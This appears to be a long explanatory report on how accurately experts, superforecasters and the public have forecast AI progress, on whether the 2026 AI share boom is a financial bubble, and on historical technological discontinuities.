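Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Both are much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, and close to the worst possible score of 1.

The experts' wins on the four questions are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because all four questions depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who expected faster progress in 2022 would have done better on every question. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes this combination of results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes the questions were independent.

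### Knowledge or optimism?

Across all 38 questions, experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The experts did worse on some climate questions. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

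The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about these climate technologies, where it was slow. People who are simply optimistic about the technology they work on would have the same record. The AI experts may still have had skill, since the climate experts were different people and two disappointing technologies are a small sample. But their results on AI don't show whether they understood language models better or were just optimistic at a time when progress was fast.

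Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles, and about ten times the gap between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* likewise describes the two groups as level with each other and well ahead of the public.

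However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend.

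Pooling forecasts cancels errors that go in different directions, but it can't fix an error that most forecasters share, and most people in the tournament underestimated AI. Suppose five people forecast a test score and say 40, 50, 55, 70 and 95. If the true score is 60, they miss by 16 points on average, while their median, 55, misses by only 5. If the true score is 90, they miss by 30 on average and their median misses by 35.

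The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserve more trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of how likely various disasters were by 2100.

### Forecasting one year ahead

The forecasters in the next test were much more optimistic about AI, and they were about right on most benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants mostly came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

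| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
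| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined forecast was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other.

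Forecasters' predictions for Cybench were far off. Epoch AI read their written explanations and identified two possible reasons. Some hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at these tasks might also be good at cyberattacks.

The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for saying 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score it.)

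Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many participants expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

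Optimists about AI can underestimate its commercial success while overestimating how much the public will worry about it. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predict real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark tasks are also easier for AI than most jobs. RE-Bench problems, for example, give clear feedback and involve little parallel work, while real AI research may involve millions of lines of code.

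Participants who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks than those who gave later dates. They were also slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI didn't compare participants who worked in AI with those who didn't, so its analysis doesn't show whether professional background helped.

There is a little evidence that specialists have real forecasting skill. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three AI Futures Project staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than most expected. Optimism alone would not explain both results, since it would have hurt their forecasts of public concern. But these were only the staff who agreed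 to share their names, and each of them overestimated progress on at least one other benchmark.

A second round closed on 25 January 2026, with forecasts for the end of 2026, so nobody can fully grade it yet. Some other forecasts from that January quickly went out of date. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and wrote Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, thought by early March that her January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete was too cautious.

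### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey that will eventually give a much better comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, whose track records are mostly in geopolitics, and to members of the public.

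"Expert" is a broader category here than "insider", since it takes in many economists and policy specialists who only study AI's effects. If working on the technology gave people a very different idea of where it was going, the computer scientists and industry members should have made different forecasts from the others. They mostly didn't. Differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. (Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel could miss an advantage that belongs to a small group with access to unreleased models.)

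The experts expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by then, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public expected 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

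The experts' forecasts varied so widely around these medians that knowing someone is an expert is little help in guessing what they will predict. For example, they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

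### The 23% that wasn't a probability

The paper at first misreported one of the panel's most quotable results. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario, the one nearest to what the leaders of AI companies predict. But titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress, not how likely that scenario was.

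The two numbers can be quite different. Suppose you think rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, you expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, you expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share you should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

Another person might also answer 34% while being sure that progress will be moderate and that a third of the panel will misjudge it. Some experts probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

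The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, but anyone will be able to count the votes. He also thought the mistake did not greatly affect the report, since several pieces of evidence support each of its main findings. titotal accepts this about the report as a whole, but thinks the answers to this question will always be hard to interpret, and would have asked directly for the probability as well.

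Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objects to the scenarios themselves. Even in the "slow" one, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. Someone who expects slower progress than that has no scenario to choose, and reading the "slow" scenario may make rapid progress seem more normal.

### Superforecasters change their minds

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely changed, from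 7.18 to 7.25.

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. The table gives median forecasts from 2026, including some about the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
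| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on a forecasting test | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Roughly level in 2026 |

The first forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed on 11 May. On 8 May, METR had added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which doubled the previous best of 1.5 hours.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to how the institute reported answers to the third question. The institute's blog post had called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment says that many of them expected AI to win early partly because the test favours it. Human scores on the test date from 2024, and many of its questions reward access to data. The institute has since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity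 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters ahead of AI in a separate contest, but not by a significant margin.

Experts and superforecasters make similar forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as an affordable system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

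These dates are easy to misread, because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. An 80% chance that it does, with half of that chance falling before 2050, makes 40% by 2050. Experts also put three quarters of the chance before 2065, which makes 60% by then. Their even odds therefore fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, since the medians may come from different people.)

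### How accurate has the panel been?

The panel's early record looks like the tournament's. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed. But a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

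In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more of the forecasts with results. AI scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, well above the 75% experts had expected by 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

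Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen. Calling this a little too optimistic seems generous, since eighteen months is three times as long as predicted, but it is far better than the record of AI promises over the past few decades. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and so had some stake in showing that the sceptics were wrong. But Todd also sits on the panel and reports that both misses in those formal forecasts came from expecting progress to be too slow.

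Scoring the panel this early also favours the optimists. If AI passes a 2030 forecast in 2026, we know then that the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a 2030 forecast was too high until 2030. Even if the panel's errors were evenly balanced, the first ones we could detect would mostly be underestimates. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because AI passed some of the forecasts years early and the tournament results showed the same pattern. But the current ranking of the groups could change as slower-moving questions resolve.

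The most accurate forecasts were about the wider economy. Todd and most other panellists expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. The same person could therefore have been far too cautious about mathematics but roughly right about jobs, and a single average score for "forecasting AI" would hide that difference.

### AI researchers and the Millennium problems

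AI researchers were far too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

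The expert panel came closer. Its median forecast in 2025 was a 60% chance by 2040, for a Brier score of 0.16. However, the panel answered several months later, and its question also counted AI that substantially helped a human mathematician. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about benchmarks, had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. This was partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

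The researchers weren't optimistic at all on this question, so their error is evidence against the idea that experts' only advantage is optimism. It is also evidence against the idea that building AI gives people a reliable sense of what it will do next. Researchers may have been misled by knowing how badly the models of 2024 handled long proofs. They also didn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, since nobody had ever had feedback on how long a machine takes to solve a famous open problem.

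The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does say so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, both groups will have excellent Brier scores, about 0.008 and 0.0001, and the result will be little evidence of which group forecasts better.

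## Is the present AI boom a financial bubble?

Some AI shares went through a boom and at least part of a bust in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether investors had overpaid. The best-known case is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) shows its shares falling 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. From there they would have had to rise 90% to regain their record. By 1 December they were about 34% below it, according to *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (The Korea Times, 2026). They fell about another 8% on 4 December.

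Over the same weeks in October and November, the Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 11.6%. The Nasdaq lost 77% after 2000, so technology shares as a whole have fallen far less than they did in the dot-com crash.

The fall had several causes. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, mention doubts about whether AI companies' share prices and spending made sense, and midterm election wins by candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction. Nvidia's chief executive was also under scrutiny because some of the company's most advanced chips had ended up in China, and interest rates were high. New political risks and higher borrowing costs can bring down a share price that was reasonable when investors paid it.

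### The money in December 2026

Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025, though not all of it is for AI. By late October these companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

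OpenAI's revenue is much smaller. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). Its adjusted operating margin was −109%, which means it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 the quarter before.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. Annualised revenue is an informal measure that scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. That period could be a quarter or a single day, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this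 year and has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that pace.

But 박 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* that OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing power up to the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be $188 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's present revenue. Investors recently valued the company at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue.

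Its rival Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the most any company has raised in one. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the shares, sold at $83, opened at $111.50. They closed that day at just over $97, fell 9.1% the next day, and by 4 December were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

News outlets disagree about how much Anthropic is worth. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) implies that the company has about 13.4 billion shares, while CBS News's figure of more than $2 trillion at the day's high implies at least 17.4 billion. The higher count may include shares that employees have a right to but don't yet own. At $120 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $1.6 trillion by the lower count and about $2.1 trillion by the higher one.

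This spending has done less for the American economy than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 of that pays for foreign equipment, only $30 counts towards GDP. The stock market boom also makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

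### The four-factor score

Goldfarb and Kirsch's four conditions for a bubble are uncertainty about who will profit, companies that depend on a single technology, a compelling story and novice investors. The journalist Brian Merchant went through these conditions with Goldfarb for an October 2025 Wired article, *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, and Goldfarb gave AI the maximum score of 8.

That was arguably a point too high at the time. The public could buy shares in Nvidia, or in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic's listing has since changed some conditions.

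| Condition | October 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty about who will profit** | High, with little public information about the leading labs' finances | Still high, but Anthropic must now publish regular accounts |
| **Shares that depend on one technology** | Chip and data-centre companies | Also a leading lab, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027 |
| **A compelling story** | Machines that could do almost any job | Much the same |
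| **Novice investors** | Able to buy suppliers' shares | Also able to buy a lab's shares directly |

The second condition changed most. Novices also got easier access. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer, worth up to $16 billion, for individual investors, though individual investors aren't necessarily novices.

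It is still unclear who will profit. OpenAI created the market for chatbots but now has less revenue than Anthropic, and both face new models from Google and Amazon. CBS News quotes a comment that people have "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic will be.

The offering included only about 6% or 7% of Anthropic's shares. When few shares are for sale, the most optimistic buyers can set the price, because pessimists who own none must borrow shares to sell them (short selling), which is harder when few are available. Listing could therefore push the price too high at first and make it more sensible later, as more shares come onto the market.

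Goldfarb had already given AI an 8, so his score can't reflect any of this. It is also hard to know how much weight an 8 deserves, because the framework has no known error rate.

### How the standard bubble test works

Economists have also tried to detect bubbles from prices alone. The most widely used method is the PSY test, named after the economists Phillips, Shi and Yu. It assumes that investors will pay more than a share's future profits are worth only if they expect the excess to keep growing. If they want a 10% return, an excess of $100 has to become $110 next year and $121 the year after. A bubble should therefore make prices accelerate, so that a share gains 2% one month, 3% the next and 4.5% the month after, rather than a steady 2% every month.

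The test takes a stretch of price history and fits an equation which, leaving out some technical terms, is

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = *a* + *b* · *y*(*t* − 1) + error

where *y* is the logarithm of the price. If *b* is zero, the price wanders at random. If *b* is positive, the price rises faster the higher it already is. The test repeats this for every sufficiently long stretch and keeps the strongest sign of a positive *b*. It then raises an alarm if that sign is stronger than 95% of simulated random prices would produce. In theory, only 5% of histories without a bubble should set it off.

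Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that this goes badly wrong during a technological revolution. They suppose that a new technology makes dividends grow unusually fast for some years, with the effect building up and then fading. Investors see this coming, so the price contains an extra term,

*T*(*t*) = δ(*t* + 1) + ρ · δ(*t* + 2) + ρ² · δ(*t* + 3) + …

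where δ is the extra dividend growth in each future year and ρ, about 0.97, discounts growth that is further away. Until the extra growth begins, *T* rises by a factor of 1/ρ each year simply because the good years are getting closer. In their model a bubble grows at exactly the same rate, so prices alone can't tell the two apart. Once the good years start to pass, *T* falls, and the ratio of price to dividends comes down as if a bubble had burst.

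Chen and colleagues simulated many such booms, none of which contained a bubble, using values typical of American shares since the Second World War. The test wrongly detected a bubble in 93% of them when applied to prices with their long-run trend removed, and in 100% when applied to the ratio of price to dividends.

Even if the test catches every real bubble, its likelihood ratio at the lower of these rates is at most

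1 / 0.93 ≈ 1.08

Someone who thought a bubble was 50% likely before the alarm should think it 52% likely afterwards. With the advertised false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio could be as high as 20, and the same person could go to 95%. At a rate of 100%, an alarm is no evidence of a bubble at all. (These rates are for the large technology booms in the simulation. Smaller ones would cause fewer false alarms.)

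### What the test found for the dot-com and AI rallies

To correct the problem, Chen and colleagues estimated how Nasdaq prices in calmer years had related to technology, as measured by productivity, patents and investment in information technology. They used the relationship to predict prices during each rally, then ran the test on the gap between actual and predicted prices.

| | Dot-com rally | AI rally, 2020–2025 |
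|---|---|---|
| **Calmer years** | 1975–1990 | 2006–2019 |
| **Standard test** | Alarms in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000 | No alarm |
| **Typical price compared with the prediction** | About 52% above | About 17% below |
| **Adjusted test** | Alarm from December 1999 to March 2000 | No alarm |

The dot-com result is weaker than it looks. The adjusted test passed only the 10% threshold, and the alarm disappeared when Chen and colleagues used slightly different calm years or older values of the technology measures. For AI, the test raised no alarm with any of the 121 sets of calm years they tried. A version with nine measures instead of three raised one, but again only at the 10% threshold.

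For the Nasdaq as a whole, the standard test found nothing unusual after 2020, even before Chen and colleagues adjusted it. The bubble signal in their full sample came from the dot-com years. These results therefore don't support their account of the AI rally, in which the standard test signals a bubble and their adjustment removes that signal.

Adjusting for each company's revenue and research spending did change the results for individual companies. Among seven of the largest technology companies, the standard test flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. After Chen and colleagues made the adjustment, only Tesla of those four was still flagged, but Apple, which had passed the standard test, was flagged too. Neither result is good evidence of an AI bubble. Tesla's long episode was in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. For Apple, the adjustment explained only 41% of the variation in the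 share price during the calm years, so the result may only mean that the prediction was poor.

The lack of an alarm also doesn't rule out a bubble. If overpriced shares make it easy for companies to raise money and build data centres, the bubble itself increases investment in information technology, and the adjustment counts that increase as justifying higher prices. In the fitted relationship, 1% more investment goes with a price about 2.1% higher, so a 20% increase would raise the predicted price by 48%, even if half the data centres stood empty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They also found no alarm when they left out investment, which suggests that investment isn't the whole explanation. But a boom can affect patents and measured productivity too.

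Their data also end in December 2025, ten months before Nvidia's record. The test detects acceleration, so it could miss shares that had been overpriced for years and rose at a steady pace.

### The case that investors are overpaying

The best argument for a bubble starts from how quickly AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest about $765 billion in AI in 2026. Suppose half goes on chips that last four years and half on buildings and power supplies that last twenty. To recover the 2026 investment, companies would have to earn about $115 billion a year, after running costs, for as long as the chips last. If the chips last six years, they would need $83 billion a year. They would also have to recover what they invest in 2027.

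OpenAI and Anthropic had only just reached a combined $100 billion of annualised revenue in July, before subtracting running costs. AI also earns money in other ways, such as by improving online advertising, but this is hard to measure from outside. A bust would also leave less behind than earlier ones did. The railways of the 1840s and the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s were useful for decades, whereas a chip from 2026 may not be worth the electricity needed to run it by 2032.

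Suppliers also finance their customers. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion more revenue. If investors value the chip maker at ten times its revenue, its shares gain $100 billion in value, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. This can be a reasonable way to help a customer grow, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its sales to that customer.

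Chen and colleagues cite research showing that companies have begun to pay for AI investment with debt as well as their own cash. This borrowing would make a bust more harmful.

In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the valuations of AI companies looked stretched. Prices then kept rising, with some interruptions, for another year. Central banks have to prepare for crashes that may never come, so they will warn about many booms that end harmlessly. Their warnings are more useful for judging how much damage a crash could do than for predicting whether one is coming.

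### The case that demand justifies the prices

Unlike many dot-com companies, the main sellers of AI equipment have enormous revenue. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, 92% of it from data centres. In its third quarter, revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). South Korea's exports more than doubled in the year to November, largely because of chips. Nvidia's shares fell while its sales were doubling, whereas the dot-com crash came as the companies' profitability was collapsing.

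However, most of those sales are other companies' capital spending. The sales show that these companies want chips, but they would want just as many if they were overestimating demand from their own customers. In that case, Nvidia's results would look excellent until the orders stopped.

Users' spending is therefore better evidence. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, and it now loses less on each dollar of sales. Its recent plateau may reflect competition more than demand for AI, since early testers disliked its latest model and customers had good alternatives. Investors seem to have been unsure which was to blame. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that CoreWeave fell 12% and the chip maker Broadcom 8.1% on the day after the news. Those drops suggest worry about the whole industry, but Anthropic's shares barely moved.

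Wang and Chen conclude that no single answer applies to all of AI. They think earnings support much of the value of the big chip and cloud companies, but they see signs of a bubble in privately held labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centres. This distinction is more useful than a verdict on AI as a whole because it shows where to look for trouble. So far, though, Nvidia, in the group they considered sounder, has lost nearly half its value within six months, while Anthropic, one of the labs they worried about, went public and its share price rose 45%. That doesn't prove them wrong, but it suggests that the groups are hard to separate, because the chip companies' earnings depend on whether the labs can keep raising money.

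### What it means when insiders call it a bubble

Several people who have spent heavily on AI have also said the boom might be a bubble. Besides Altman and Taylor of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that a bubble was possible and that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought moving too slowly was the greater risk. In November 2025 Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if it ended badly.

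Their statements don't contradict their spending. Suppose Meta loses $200 billion if it builds too much and misses out on $1 trillion if it builds too little. (The second number is invented.) Building is the better bet if the chance *p* that AI pays off satisfies

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 200

which means any chance above one in six. Zuckerberg could think that AI spending will probably turn out to be a waste and still be right to spend the money. Each of Meta's competitors can reason the same way, so together they may build far more than customers will ever pay for. Heavy spending by well-informed companies is therefore poor evidence that the spending will pay off.

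The remarks deserve a little weight as evidence of a bubble, because executives usually gain from enthusiasm about their industry. Pichai's deserves more than most because it included his own company, Alphabet. A general remark that investors are overexcited carries almost no risk for chief executives and makes them look prudent whatever happens. None of these statements came with a date or a probability. Altman made his in August 2025, more than a year before AI shares began their autumn fall, and investors still value OpenAI at over a trillion dollars.

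Insiders' financial decisions would be more informative. Executives who believed their company's shares were overpriced would sell their own, and would buy other companies with shares instead of cash. But founders also sell to buy houses or spread their risks, so a few sales are weak evidence. Unusually large sales at many AI companies at once would be harder to attribute to personal reasons.

### How to tell an overpriced share from a risky one

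Whether the boom is a bubble, as defined here, depends on what investors could reasonably have expected when they bought. The most direct check is to calculate the profit needed to justify a price. Suppose investors who buy Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.6 trillion to $2.1 trillion want a return of 10% a year for five years, and that the company will then be valued at 25 times its yearly profit. Anthropic would have to earn about $103 billion to $135 billion a year by then, roughly as much as the most profitable technology companies earned in 2025. That may be ambitious, but it isn't absurd for a company whose products could do a large share of office work.

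A single estimate like this can't prove much. Wang and Chen point out that when a share looks too expensive, either investors or the person doing the calculation may be wrong. Several other observations would help.

| What to look at | Suggests overpricing | Suggests a sound but risky investment |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit forecasts from before a crash** | Even optimistic ones fell short of what the price required | Reasonable ones supported the price, and bad news came later |
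| **Why people bought** | Mostly to sell to someone else at a higher price | Mostly for a share of future profits |
| **Who pays for AI in the end** | Mainly companies that AI suppliers have financed | Mainly outside customers, who keep paying after discounts end |
| **Rents for older AI chips** | Fall much faster than their owners had planned for | Hold up long enough to repay the cost |

Wang and Chen cite a study by Greenwood and colleagues (2019) that shows why a crash alone isn't enough to prove there was a bubble. After an industry's shares have risen sharply, a crash becomes more likely, but the average return isn't necessarily lower, because some industries' shares keep rising. Buying into such a boom could therefore be a fair bet with a high chance of a large loss.

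The first row of the table will be easiest to check for Anthropic. Now that its shares trade publicly, analysts will publish dated profit forecasts, and after any crash people can compare the share price with what those forecasts could justify. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have little information except leaked figures.

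## Is AI progress breaking away from earlier trends?

On broad tests, AI has improved two to three times as fast since late 2024 as it did before, but no model has jumped years ahead of the trend. Mathematics may be an exception. In six months of 2026, AI systems and mathematicians resolved more famous open problems than were resolved in the previous 34 years.

### Counting the years gained at once

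To judge how likely AI is to leap forward, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected sudden leaps in the history of other technologies. It measures a leap by extending the earlier trend and working out how many years of ordinary progress arrived at once:

years gained = (new record − record the trend predicted) / earlier gain per year

Explosives are the clearest case of a break from an earlier trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) compares them by how much TNT it takes to match one unit of each explosive. This figure rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the earlier trend was linear, that jump equaled about 3 million years of progress. If it was exponential, the figure had been doubling every 500 years, and the jump equaled 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of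 progress. The two estimates are very far apart, but both are well beyond ordinary progress.

The steamship *Great Eastern* is harder to judge. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend in British warships. But the growth of warships had been accelerating, and if that acceleration is extrapolated, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. AI raises the same difficulty, because a model may be far above a straight-line trend but close to a curve that was already bending upwards.

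A leap in one measure can also come from steady progress in another. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been gradually gaining speed for over a decade, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

AI Impacts studied 37 trends and found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of the earlier trend, and five that clearly jumped between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable. These counts don't measure the fraction of technologies that make such jumps, because AI Impacts mostly examined cases that somebody had suggested might be discontinuous, and it counted the first two transatlantic telegraph cables as separate jumps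 in the same trend.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* examined a separate list of 50 technologies and found big discontinuities in 12. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50, or 8%, would have had a leap as large and clear as AI Impacts' ten. The author thinks even 8% may be too high.

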